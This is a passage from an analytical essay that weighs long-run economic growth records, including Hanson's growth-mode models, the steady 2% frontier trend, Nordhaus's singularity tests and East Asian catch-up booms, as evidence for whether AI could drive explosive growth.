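The first row shows the growth of the largest animal brains, which is not part of the economic model. Hanson added it for comparison, on the grounds that a human economy could not start until brains reached human size.

The mode with a 58-year doubling time matches no obvious era. Hanson thought it appeared in the fit only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum of two exponentials allows. A fit with three terms instead of four was visibly much worse.

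### Letting the eras blend

To allow slow transitions without an extra era, Hanson replaced the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use for combining things that can partly replace each other:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a controls how they combine. If a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. If a is very large, total output is close to whichever mode is larger, so the switch is sudden. If a is close to 0, the modes strengthen each other and the change takes much longer.

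| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Growth compared with the mode before | Doublings of output | Value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 times as fast | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 240 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 145 times | More than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson explains the two values of a by arguing that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farming.

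In this blended model, growth takes about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way from the hunting rate to the farming rate. The equivalent change from farming to industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230, so the present falls in the middle of the model's industrial transition. Both periods are calculated from Hanson's fitted values.

The average error was 1.7%, almost the same as for the four-term model, and each version has eight adjustable numbers.

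### From past jumps to the next one

Hanson assumed that every jump in the doubling time is a random draw from the same distribution, so dividing today's doubling time by the size of any past jump gives a forecast of the next era's doubling time. This is the ratio rule applied to total output.

| Past jump | Next doubling time, four-term model | Next doubling time, blended model |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 0.1 years | 2.1 weeks |
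| Hunting to farming | 0.05 years | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to the unnamed mode | 1 year | – |
| Unnamed mode to industry | 4 years | – |
| Farming to industry | – | 2.3 weeks |

Two models that fit the past about equally well therefore imply very different futures. Doubling every four years means growth of 19% a year, below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Doubling every two weeks would multiply output by about 67 million in a year.

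Most of this disagreement arises because the four-term model splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps, which produce the two slowest forecasts. Counting the fall in doubling time from 860 years to 15 as a single 57-fold jump would make the next doubling time about three months. The forecasts would then range from three weeks to three months, instead of three weeks to four years.

Hanson's forecast has changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, which announced the idea on a mailing list in June 1998, Hanson expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In May 2000, Hanson wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the October 2000 version, as quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, the wording was "could see", with a doubling time of about two weeks or less. In the abstract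 of the later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

Hanson restated the argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* in 2008, saying that a jump like the past two would speed growth up by 60 to 250 times, so an economy that doubles in 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. Getting roughly a week to a month requires starting from the blended model's doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached.

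### Checking the model against events

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. Output actually rose 37-fold. The four-term model predicted a 35-fold rise. The blended model predicted only a 22-fold rise because, with the shorter data, it put the arrival of the industrial mode in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the models estimate growth rates more accurately than dates.

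World growth since 2000 is also evidence against the model's growth rate. In the blended model, the farming and industrial modes contribute equally in 2020, so growth that year should be the average of their rates, 0.08% and 11%, or about 5.5%. Actual world growth has been roughly 3%. The next table extends this calculation to earlier periods and compares the results with the growth rates in Roodman's data. The model figures are continuously compounded rates at the middle of each period.

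| Period | Actual growth per year | Four-term model | Blended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.5% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 1990–2010 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 4.5% | 5.4% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Hanson, because he used De Long's preferred series, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth since 1800 to allow for new goods. With that addition, actual growth in the 2010s was about 4.3%, close to the four-term model's figure but still more than a point below the blended model's. The blended model also has growth rising steadily since 1950, whereas actual growth fell. On this evidence, the blended model, which Hanson preferred, is the worse of the two.

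Correcting the error does little to make the forecast less extreme, however. Dividing an actual doubling time of about 20 years by each of the blended model's three jumps gives a next doubling time of four to seven weeks.

The predicted dates have done worse. Hanson assumed that output doubles a similar number of times in each era. If the industrial era had lasted as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996 under the blended model. The four-term model gave 1963, 2032 and 2066. In 2008 Hanson counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and wrote that the next transition seemed overdue. It is at least as reasonable to conclude that eras do not last for a fixed number of doublings. Using the 16 doublings of brain growth instead moves the date to about 2075, but those are doublings of brain size, not economic output.

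Hanson has also looked for support in prehistory. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he writes that his model predicts a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to nearly the full farming-era growth rate about 5,000 years ago, with no revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cited stone-tipped spears from South Africa that were 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan whose artefacts resembled those of much later sites. These finds suggest that change was gradual, but a continuous curve would also predict that. They also fit poorly with the blended model, in which the acceleration into farming takes about 2,400 years.

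### Was the Industrial Revolution a separate event?

Hanson's forecast assumes that the past divides into eras. Garfinkel, who doubts the continuous curve, leans towards a looser version of this view. He thinks the Industrial Revolution may have been a phase transition, in which some barrier to growth fell or a new feedback loop began, and growth went from slow to fast within a few centuries. In the discussion beneath *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he bases this mainly on what historians know about how economies worked, because the growth figures are so poor.

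Part of the case for separate eras is where industrialisation began. If larger populations produce more inventions, a large country should have had the advantage. China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, yet historians generally think its technology made little progress in the same period. A growth curve for the whole world doesn't have to predict which country industrialises first, but the mechanism behind it should help predict this.

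Another part is that barriers can hold growth down for a long time. For much of its history South Korea grew perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea, mostly because their institutions differed. Early economies may also have faced barriers. Nearly all their energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and they could use wind and water power only where they found it. Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable for British firms to invent labour-saving machines. The machines raised wages further, which made the next round of invention profitable too.

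Christiano, who prefers the continuous curve, finds the long list of possible causes unconvincing. Energy, education, finance, law and attitudes to progress all changed, but unless something made them change together, their effects would arrive at different times and add up to a smooth acceleration. He is more sympathetic to treating farming as a separate event. Total food is the sum of what people forage and what they farm, so growth could change quite suddenly once the farmed part became large.

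Doubling times also seem to have shortened gradually. In Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, world output takes 1,000 years to double after the year 0, and the next doublings take 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. If there had been two eras of constant growth with a quick switch between them, several doublings of about 900 years would be followed by several of about 15. The last few doublings do resemble a steady era, but about five fall between the old rate and the new one, so the transition lasted about as many doublings as the industrial era that followed it.

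Garfinkel replied that the changes happened within the same few centuries and that some caused others, though he admitted that historians' explanations of the sequence are never fully satisfying. He also distrusted the exact shape of the curve after 1500, partly because potatoes and maize from the Americas raised populations elsewhere at about that time.

Garfinkel's view does not help Hanson's forecast much. Garfinkel calls the three exponentials the neatest alternative to the continuous curve, but thinks it more likely that growth within the earlier eras was irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling. If farming societies had no typical growth rate, the size of the jump to industry depends on which farming centuries a forecaster averages.

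Roodman has seen no simple theory that would make growth accelerate in episodes. He points out that Hanson's sum of growth modes, taken literally, means that every later mode was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. This is hard to believe of industry. World output in 1903 could have supported a few billion people at subsistence. Working backward from there at one doubling every 15 years, the industrial sector would have been smaller than one person's output before the early fifteenth century.

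Hanson offers a less literal explanation, in which a new growth mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The number of chances to discover one might also grow with the economy. This is more plausible and gives a reason to measure an era's length in doublings, but the fitted equations do not include it.

### What two transitions can show

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky argues that even if the continuous curve is wrong, a good replacement would probably still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. The industrial era is much shorter and faster than the eras before it, and if a new mode of growth has appeared before, another could follow. This argument does not depend on Hanson's exact numbers. Karnofsky calls Hanson's extrapolation a best guess if the sequence of eras follows a pattern, but concedes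 that there is no strong reason to expect one. He also thinks relying on separate eras would make his overall case somewhat weaker.

That is enough to answer anyone who rules out a new mode because growth has been steady lately, since separate eras would also produce a long steady period just before a transition. It is less clear that it gives a "good chance" of a transition this century, because two past transitions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Suppose every doubling of output carries the same chance of a transition. Hunting, farming and industry together have had about 27 doublings and two transitions, which makes the chance roughly 7% per doubling. If output doubles every 20 years, the chance over the next century is about 30%, but the 95% range runs from 4% to 74%.

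The unit of time matters even more. Two transitions in two million years make the chance of one in any given century about 1 in 10,000. Doublings of output are a better unit than calendar years if a larger economy has more chances to find a new way of growing, but calendar years are better if transitions depend on slow or accidental changes unrelated to output, and two transitions are too few to tell which is right.

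The size of the next jump is just as uncertain. The hunting growth rate before 10,000 BCE depends on only two population estimates. If the same growth had taken 200,000 years instead of two million, hunters' output would have doubled about every 22,000 years, and farming would have sped growth up about 24-fold instead of 240-fold. A 24-fold jump from the industrial rate in the blended model gives a doubling time of about three months instead of 1.3 weeks.

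Using a different scaling rule changes the answer more than any of these corrections. In the four-term model, growth rose from 0.08% a year under farming to 4.7% under industry, an increase of about 4.6 percentage points. If the next era added the same number of percentage points, growth would be a little over 9% a year, a doubling time of about eight years.

Even if another jump comes, we can infer very little from the pattern about what follows it. In a 1999 mailing-list message, *Is lifespan following Moore's Law*, Hanson thought it presumptuous to project dozens of ever faster modes from about four, but "probably safe" to project one or maybe two. Roodman notes that Hanson's logic has no natural stopping point, since an economy that doubles every few days would soon complete its share of doublings, and in the next mode it might double in seconds. Roodman also gives significant weight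 to the possibility that all the accelerations are already in the past.

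## Should the steady growth of the last 150 years outweigh the longer record?

A forecaster who trusts neither the continuous curve nor the separate eras can start from modern growth instead. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since the 1870s, which Halperin calls the most important fact in modern macroeconomics. In November 2026 he described the forecaster's problem as choosing whether to anchor on the constant growth of the last 150 years or on the much longer record, in which growth speeds up.

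There are good reasons to use the last 150 years as the baseline. Running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web all transformed daily life, yet growth on Halperin's chart stayed on the same trend. Someone in 1870 who foresaw all five might well have predicted an acceleration, and would have been wrong. The data for this period are also far better than for earlier centuries, and its corporations, patents, research laboratories and mass schooling are much more like today's institutions than medieval England's were.

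However, the steady 2% is growth in frontier output per person, while the acceleration appears in total world output. World output growth rose from under 1% a year in the mid-nineteenth century to almost 5% in the 1950s and 1960s, then fell back, while the American per-person trend hardly changed.

### How steady is 2%?

The trend is steady over a century and much less so over a generation. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, give these averages for growth in output per person:

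| Period | United States | Rich countries (OECD members) |
|---|---|---|
| 1901–1930 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 1931–1960 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 1961–1990 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 1991–2017 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Over thirty years, 1.4% annual growth raises incomes by about half, while 2.5% more than doubles them. A forecaster looking 10 or 15 years ahead should expect growth to differ from 2% by about half a percentage point, even if nothing fundamental changes.

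Roodman's GWP figures allow a rough test of how well recent growth has predicted later growth. If a forecaster at the start of each period in the data since 1500 had predicted that growth would continue at the previous period's rate, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 2.7 for 1700–1820, 1.6 for 1820–1870, 2.5 for 1870–1913 and 2.7 for 1950–1970. In the other five periods, it would have been within about 40% of the actual rate.

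Even during the Industrial Revolution, then, a forecast that recent growth would continue was never off by as much as a factor of three for the next period. But the errors built up over several periods, and a forecaster in 1700 who expected growth to stay at 0.19% would have been off by a factor of 11 for 1870 to 1913. Assuming that recent growth will continue therefore works over decades but not over centuries. Starting from today's 3%, an error of a factor of 2.7 would mean world growth of about 8% a year, and a factor of 11 would mean more than 30%.

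### The ideas equation

Growth theory offers a reason not to treat 2% as a constant of nature. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, sets out a simple version of the relationship between research and growth. Output is technology times labour, Y = A × L, so output per person rises at the same rate as technology. Society spends a fraction λ of its output on research, and the amount of new technology each year is (λY)^β. The growth rate of technology is this amount divided by the existing stock:

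g = (λL)^β ÷ A^(1−β)

The exponent β measures the returns to research. If β is above 1, growth heads towards infinity, and if it is exactly 1, growth is proportional to the size of the workforce. If β is below 1, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder to achieve, because A is in the denominator of the growth rate.

In this last case, growth stays constant only if research inputs keep increasing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. If λ is fixed and the workforce grows at a rate n, growth settles at

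g = n × β ÷ (1−β)

With β at 2/3 and a workforce growing by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If the workforce stays constant, the growth rate eventually falls toward zero. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model. The economist Charles Jones developed the approach in the 1990s.

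Growth stayed at 2% over the twentieth century while the number of researchers multiplied. One explanation is that the extra researchers were needed to stop growth from falling. Part of the increase came from a rising share of people and money going into research, which can't continue forever. Suppose β is 1/2 and the workforce and the research share each grow by 1% a year. Growth is then 2%, but it falls towards 1% once the share stops rising.

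The next table shows how slowly these changes work, assuming β is 2/3 and growth starts at 2% a year. In the last column, the research share doubles immediately and then stays at its new level.

| Years later | Workforce keeps growing 1% a year | Workforce stops growing | Research share doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
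| 150 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

If the workforce stopped growing, the slowdown over the first 50 years would be half a percentage point, smaller than two of the three changes between neighbouring periods in the American record. The conditions that produced 2% growth could therefore end without economists being able to detect it in the data. Other forces may also slow growth. Liu and McKibbin's *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* reports that existing studies generally expect growth in world output per person to keep slowing because of ageing populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education.

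The equation can also produce the long record. While better technology still led to larger populations, L rose along with A. With β at 2/3, growth accelerates whenever population grows more than half as fast as technology. Once birth rates fell, growth could level off. A forecaster who accepts this explanation doesn't need to pick one of Halperin's anchors, because the same process would have produced both records under different conditions.

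Future growth then depends on how fast research effort will grow. If, for example, AI systems that could do research made the supply of research labour grow by 10% a year, the formula would give growth of 20%. The values of β here are only illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. With β at 1/2, the same increase in research labour would give 10%.

### Benjamin Jones on bottlenecks

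In his review of Davidson's study, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones gives different evidence that modern growth has been hard to change. Computers are already excellent tools for production and research, and the number of calculations a given budget buys has risen by over 30% a year. Yet growth has not accelerated during the digital era, and US productivity growth has if anything slowed.

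He attributes this to bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, but this kind of progress now adds little to GDP. As farming became more productive, food became cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Spending moved to things that are hard to improve, such as mending broken limbs or travelling across town. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

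Nordhaus tested for the effect using American spending in 89 categories since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending over time, as Baumol's theory predicts. But the shift slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, so bottlenecks in the American data have worsened very slowly.

Estimates differ on how much bottlenecks would limit the gains from a much larger advance. Jones calculated that if AI made half of all economic tasks infinitely productive, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using what he understood to be a standard value for how easily tasks replace one another, got a fourfold rise. Spread over 20 years, a 50% rise adds about 2% a year to growth and a fourfold rise about 7%. Even on Davidson's figure, growth would reach 30% a year only if the change took about five years or less.

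Jones accepts that AI could in theory change the growth path by multiplying the number of human-equivalent researchers, which would have the same effect as increasing L in the ideas equation. He doubts this would be enough, because science also needs experiments. If an AI system needed a bigger particle collider to choose between theories, everyone would still have to wait for someone to build it.

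Jones prefers to measure the past acceleration in growth as a difference rather than a ratio. Growth has risen by about three percentage points, and adding three points to today's world growth rate gives about 6%. Davidson replied that an economist who reasoned this way in 1600 would have doubted that growth could ever reach 3%.

Davidson's example is a good reason not to treat the recent baseline as certain. It gives little reason to abandon that baseline as a default, because the modern trend has continued through the arrival of several technologies that looked capable of breaking it. The steady record should get most of the weight while its causes continue, and much less if research stops depending on how many people are available to do it.

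### What statistical forecasts do with the record

Climate economists need growth forecasts for a century or more because future output affects both emissions and the ability to cope with warming. Their methods are an example of forecasting from the modern era alone.

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, compared a survey of experts with a statistical projection based on long-run trends. They estimated median growth in world output per person at 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Both methods showed much more uncertainty about growth than climate studies usually assume. Christensen and colleagues calculated a more than 35% chance that emissions concentrations would exceed those in the most severe standard climate scenario.

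That is wide for climate economics but narrow compared with the AI debate. If the distribution is bell-shaped, average growth of 10% a year would be seven standard deviations above the median, which is practically impossible. A growth explosion late in the century would raise the 90-year average less. Growth of 2% until 2090 and 30% for the following decade would average about 4.8%, and the chance of an average that high under the same distribution is a little under 1%.

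Müller and colleagues modeled output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They first smoothed out movements shorter than about 15 years, which removed recessions and booms. They then split each country's income into a common trend, which follows the rich countries, and the country's own distance from that trend. These distances typically take more than 200 years to halve.

| Forecast of output per person | Period | Central growth rate | Range with about a two-thirds chance |
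|---|---|---|---|
| World, Christensen and colleagues | 2010–2100 | 2.1% | 1.0% to 3.2%, if bell-shaped |
| World, Müller and colleagues | 100 years from 2017 | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.0% |
| Rich-country trend, Müller and colleagues | 100 years from 2017 | 1.9% | 0.9% to 2.7% |

For the United States, the two-thirds range is 0.6% to 2.7% a year over 50 years and 0.7% to 2.6% over 100. For the world, a century of growth at the bottom of the range would make people about three times as rich as in 2017, while a century at the top, which is still only 3% a year, would make them about 18 times as rich.

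The model lets trend growth drift over time. How far it can drift depends on the standard deviation of the trend growth rate, and Müller and colleagues found that 118 years of data provided almost no information about it. Their estimate from the data, about 1.1 percentage points, was close to their initial assumption. When they raised that assumption by half, the range for the rich-country trend widened only to between 0.5% and 2.9%.

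An assumption of this size practically rules out a change of era. Even at the upper end of the estimates, where trend growth averages 3.56% a year with a standard deviation of 1.76 points, trend growth of 10% would be about 3.7 standard deviations above average. The chance of that is roughly 1 in 8,000 at any given time, and the chance of 30% growth is effectively zero. No such change happened between 1900 and 2017, so these low odds mostly reflect the choice of a bell curve and its assumed spread.

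Some forecasters explicitly exclude explosive growth. *The Social Cost of Carbon*, a set of projections for valuing climate damage, limits growth in each country's output per person. For each length of time, the limits are the more extreme of the growth rates in Maddison's data and those from an expert survey, which run from −0.88% to +5.1% a year. Any projection outside the limits is set to the nearest one. This changes less than 1% of projections at each end, so it hardly matters for ordinary forecasts, but because of it nobody can use the results as evidence against explosive growth.

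A longer sample would help only a little. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) considered applying a similar statistical method to 25 countries in Maddison's data and noted that 12 had no annual figures before 1870. The countries with the longest records are also unusually developed, so their growth doesn't represent the world's.

Laplace's rule of succession, a much cruder method, gives a very different answer. It estimates the chance of an event that has never occurred from the number of times it could have occurred. After 150 years without a lasting break in frontier growth, the rule gives about a 14% chance of at least one break in the next 25 years. The break could as easily be a slowdown as an acceleration, and the rule ignores everything known about causes. But it shows that 150 years without a break are too few to justify odds of thousands to one.

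The statistical models do better on the questions they were built for. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested six of them on long records for ten economic variables. It reports that simple models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning that outcomes fell inside the predicted ranges about as often as they should. Müller and colleagues also checked their own model by fitting it only to data up to 1977. About half of the countries then landed in the lowest quarter of the predictions for performance relative to the common trend. Forecasts starting in 1987 and 1997 did better. None of these tests can show how well the models would forecast a new era.

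### Nordhaus's tests

Another approach is to look for early signs that the modern trend is ending. Nordhaus defined an economic singularity, for practical purposes, as growth above 20% a year, and worked out what the economy should look like as growth approaches that rate.

In his model, firms produce output with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. What matters is how easily firms can replace one with the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, cheap computers eventually stop mattering because labour holds everything back. If it is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income and labour matters less and less. Growth in output is then

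g(Y) = α × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1−α) × g(L)

where α is capital's share of income, g(K) is growth in the amount of capital, g(A) is growth in its efficiency and g(L) is growth in labour. With a constant workforce and effective capital growing by 10% a year, output grows by 4% when α is 40% and by 8% when α is 80%. Faster growth in output also pays for more capital, so the process feeds on itself. Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital becoming 10% more efficient each year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years.

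He derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data. The table compares his results with the July 2026 reading in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which reuses three of the tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Omitted, hard to measure |
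| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Omitted, could point either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | One strong and two mild |
| Official figures miss fast productivity growth | Negative | Omitted, no regular data |

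In Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes off when capital's share reaches about 80%, and he estimated how long the two positive trends would take to get there. Capital's share had been rising by just under half a percentage point a year since 2000, so it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

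The test for productivity growth is the most direct, and its result was clearly negative. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus's estimated dates for reaching the threshold are weaker evidence because he extended past trends at a constant pace. In his own model the process speeds up as capital's share rises, so the trends could stay slow for decades and then reach the threshold much sooner than he estimated.

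### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 American indicators and updates them monthly. For each one, its researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulate the values they would expect if the trend had gone flat after 2010. They count a latest value above 80% of the simulations as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence.

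Between May and 1 July 2026, the number of neutral indicators fell from seven to six and the number giving mild evidence of transformation rose from three to four, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Two gave strong evidence in both months. The Lab saw no decisive evidence in either month.

The neutral group contains the most important indicators. Growth in output, energy use, labour productivity and total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) stayed close to usual levels. Two other neutral indicators measure the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. This share would reach 100% if machines could build more machines without human labour. For electronics, it was flat or slightly falling. Real interest rates and electricity generation gave mild evidence.

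Each indicator is designed to have about a 20% chance of giving at least mild evidence under a flat trend, so the Lab should expect two or three positive readings out of 12 even if nothing had changed. It found six. If the indicators were independent, the chance of six or more would be about 2%, but several of them measure overlapping parts of the same investment boom.

The two strong readings are also weaker evidence about AI than their label suggests. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets were both rising long before 2019. The researchers deliberately compare new values with a flat trend, so a series that keeps rising at its old pace counts as evidence. Nordhaus's two positive results came from the same broad trends nearly a decade earlier.

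Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI had so far had only small effects on aggregate productivity growth, despite a sharp rise in data-centre investment. They thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI, and most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

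These readings support using about 2% as the baseline for frontier growth in 2026, but they can't show how long that rate will last. American growth now varies so little from year to year that a jump to 10% would be obvious within a year or two, whereas an observer in industrialising Britain might have needed a century of data to notice that growth had accelerated. Even so, the growth indicators would give little warning before such a jump.

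## What do catch-up booms and past growth spurts that faded add?

The United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, but several poorer countries have grown at 7% to 9% a year for a decade or more. These booms are the best-measured cases of growth anywhere near the rates that some forecasters expect from AI. Bursts of growth also occurred long before the Industrial Revolution but later faded. A forecaster who takes the Industrial Revolution as the only precedent ignores both kinds of evidence.

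### How fast countries catch up

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, divide each country's record into periods of fairly steady growth, each at least eight years long, and list every period they found in which output per person grew faster than 6% a year. The table shows the best-known East Asian booms.

| Country | Period | Growth per year | Growth per year in the next period |
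|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 1962–1982 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–1991 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| China | 1977–1991 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| China | 1991–2010 | 8.6% | Boom continuing when the data end |

China's fastest decade was 2000 to 2010, when output per person grew by 9.7% a year. Over the 33 years from 1977, Chinese incomes rose more than 13-fold.

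Copying can be faster than inventing. A country at the technological frontier has to discover an improvement before using it, and most attempts fail, while a poorer country can buy proven machines and adopt tested methods. It can also adopt decades of improvements at once, for example by building a modern steel mill without first building the earlier kinds.

The size of the income gap limits how long catch-up growth can last. Suppose a country has a tenth of the frontier's income and grows at 9% a year while the frontier grows at 2%. It catches up in about 35 years, and after that its growth depends on new inventions, as the frontier's does. Catch-up growth is therefore a long transition between income levels, and its speed is weak evidence of how fast the frontier can advance.

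### How often countries speed up

Accelerations are common. In *Growth Accelerations* (2004), Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik searched the records of 110 countries for years between 1957 and 1992 when growth in output per person rose by at least two percentage points. They counted a case only if the higher growth lasted at least eight years and averaged at least 3.5% a year. Output also had to pass its earlier peak, which excludes simple recoveries.

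They found 83 accelerations, and 60 of the 110 countries had at least one. A country had about a 2.7% chance of starting one in any given year, or roughly one in four per decade. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average, with a median of 4.0. By the end of a typical eight-year episode, output was almost 40% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

The accelerations were also hard to predict. Most were unrelated to political change or economic reform, and most reforms produced no acceleration. A lack of warning signs today is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay at its current rate.

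But the large accelerations happened in countries with a lot of catching up to do, and those in the richest countries were much smaller. Growth in the United States rose from 0.9% to 3.9% a year in 1961, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand also reached 3.6% to 3.8% around that time. Only two of the accelerations that Hausmann and colleagues list took growth above 10%: Botswana's from 1969 and Haiti's from 1990. Haiti's figure of 12.7% is hard to believe, since the country had a coup in 1991 and then a trade embargo.

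Catch-up booms and growth spurts that faded do not help much in choosing a scaling rule. South Korea's growth rose from 0.6% to 6.9% in 1962. Multiplying today's frontier growth of 2% by the same factor, 11.5, gives 23% a year, while adding the same increase, 6.3 percentage points, gives 8.3%. Japan's growth rose from 5.8% to 9.0% in 1958, which gives 3.1% by multiplying and 5.2% by adding. In more than a fifth of the cases that Hausmann and colleagues could follow for longer, the economy had been shrinking beforehand, so the ratio is meaningless.

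### How quickly fast growth ends

Pritchett and Summers measured how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next. The correlation between growth in neighbouring decades since 1950 was only 0.24 to 0.36, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Differences in past growth explained 6% to 13% of the differences in later growth.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The average country grew by about 2% a year, and about 30% of a country's lead over that average carried over into the next decade. A country growing at 7% is five points above average, so the best simple forecast for the next decade is 2% plus 1.5 points, or 3.5%. Booms persisted somewhat more than slumps. When Pritchett and Summers estimated the two separately, about 44% of an above-average country's lead carried over, which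 would raise the forecast to 4.2%.

The list of booms above 6% gives a similar result. It contains 28 periods, and the fastest, in Trinidad and Tobago, averaged 9.8%. The median length was nine years, just above the eight-year minimum. Of the 21 booms that had ended by 2010, 19 were followed by slower growth, and the median rate in the following period was 2.1%. The other two, the first South Korean and Chinese booms, were followed by faster ones.

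Closing the gap with the frontier can explain why Japan slowed down, but many booms ended long before the country had caught up. Brazil grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for the next 22 years, though it was still far poorer than the United States. Pritchett and Summers estimated how the risk of a marked slowdown in or near a given year depends on income and current growth. For a country with China's 2011 income and average growth, the risk was 4.5%. Raising its income to $20,000 increased the risk to 5.7%, while raising its growth to China's rate increased it to 14.4%. They expected China to slow mainly because rapid growth tends not to last.

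Their result is strong evidence against assuming that one country's boom will continue. It is weaker evidence about growth from AI, because it compares countries with a world average of about 2%. If AI raised growth everywhere, that average would rise, and these data don't show how likely that is.

Regression to the mean also fits the steady growth at the frontier. Pritchett and Summers point out that extending Denmark's growth rate of 1.9% a year between 1890 and 1916 would have predicted its income in 2010 to within about 1.3%. This method worked for Denmark because it was already growing at close to the average rate, but it would have failed badly for Japan in 1970.

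### A floor or a ceiling?

In a 2023 debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argued that double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea helps rule out a very low starting probability for explosive growth. Clancy accepted that such cases "get within sight of the levels" Besiroglu had in mind, but added that few people attribute them, or the Industrial Revolution, to an influx of intelligence.

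Proponents can cite the booms against the objection that people and institutions could never keep up with growth of 10% a year. Such growth requires factories, housing, ports and power stations to multiply within a few years, and workers, banks and governments to adapt just as fast. East Asia managed something close to this for decades, so a forecast of 10% for one country can't be dismissed on those grounds.

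Sceptics can take the same record as evidence of a limit on growth. In the earlier example, the poorer country had a tenfold gap to close, using technology that already existed. If technology were the only constraint, it could have grown at 30% a year and caught up in less than ten years. No country has come close. Something other than a shortage of ideas held growth in the fastest-growing economies below about 10% a year, and AI would have to remove that obstacle as well as supply the ideas. Clancy lists many possible obstacles, including the time experiments take and the need for permission to build.

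Both readings are reasonable, but the evidence for a floor applies only up to about 10% a year, the rate in the best East Asian decade. Besiroglu's own threshold is about 20%. The ceiling could also rise, because Japan and China had to build everything with human workers, who take years to train, and a large supply of capable robots would remove that constraint.

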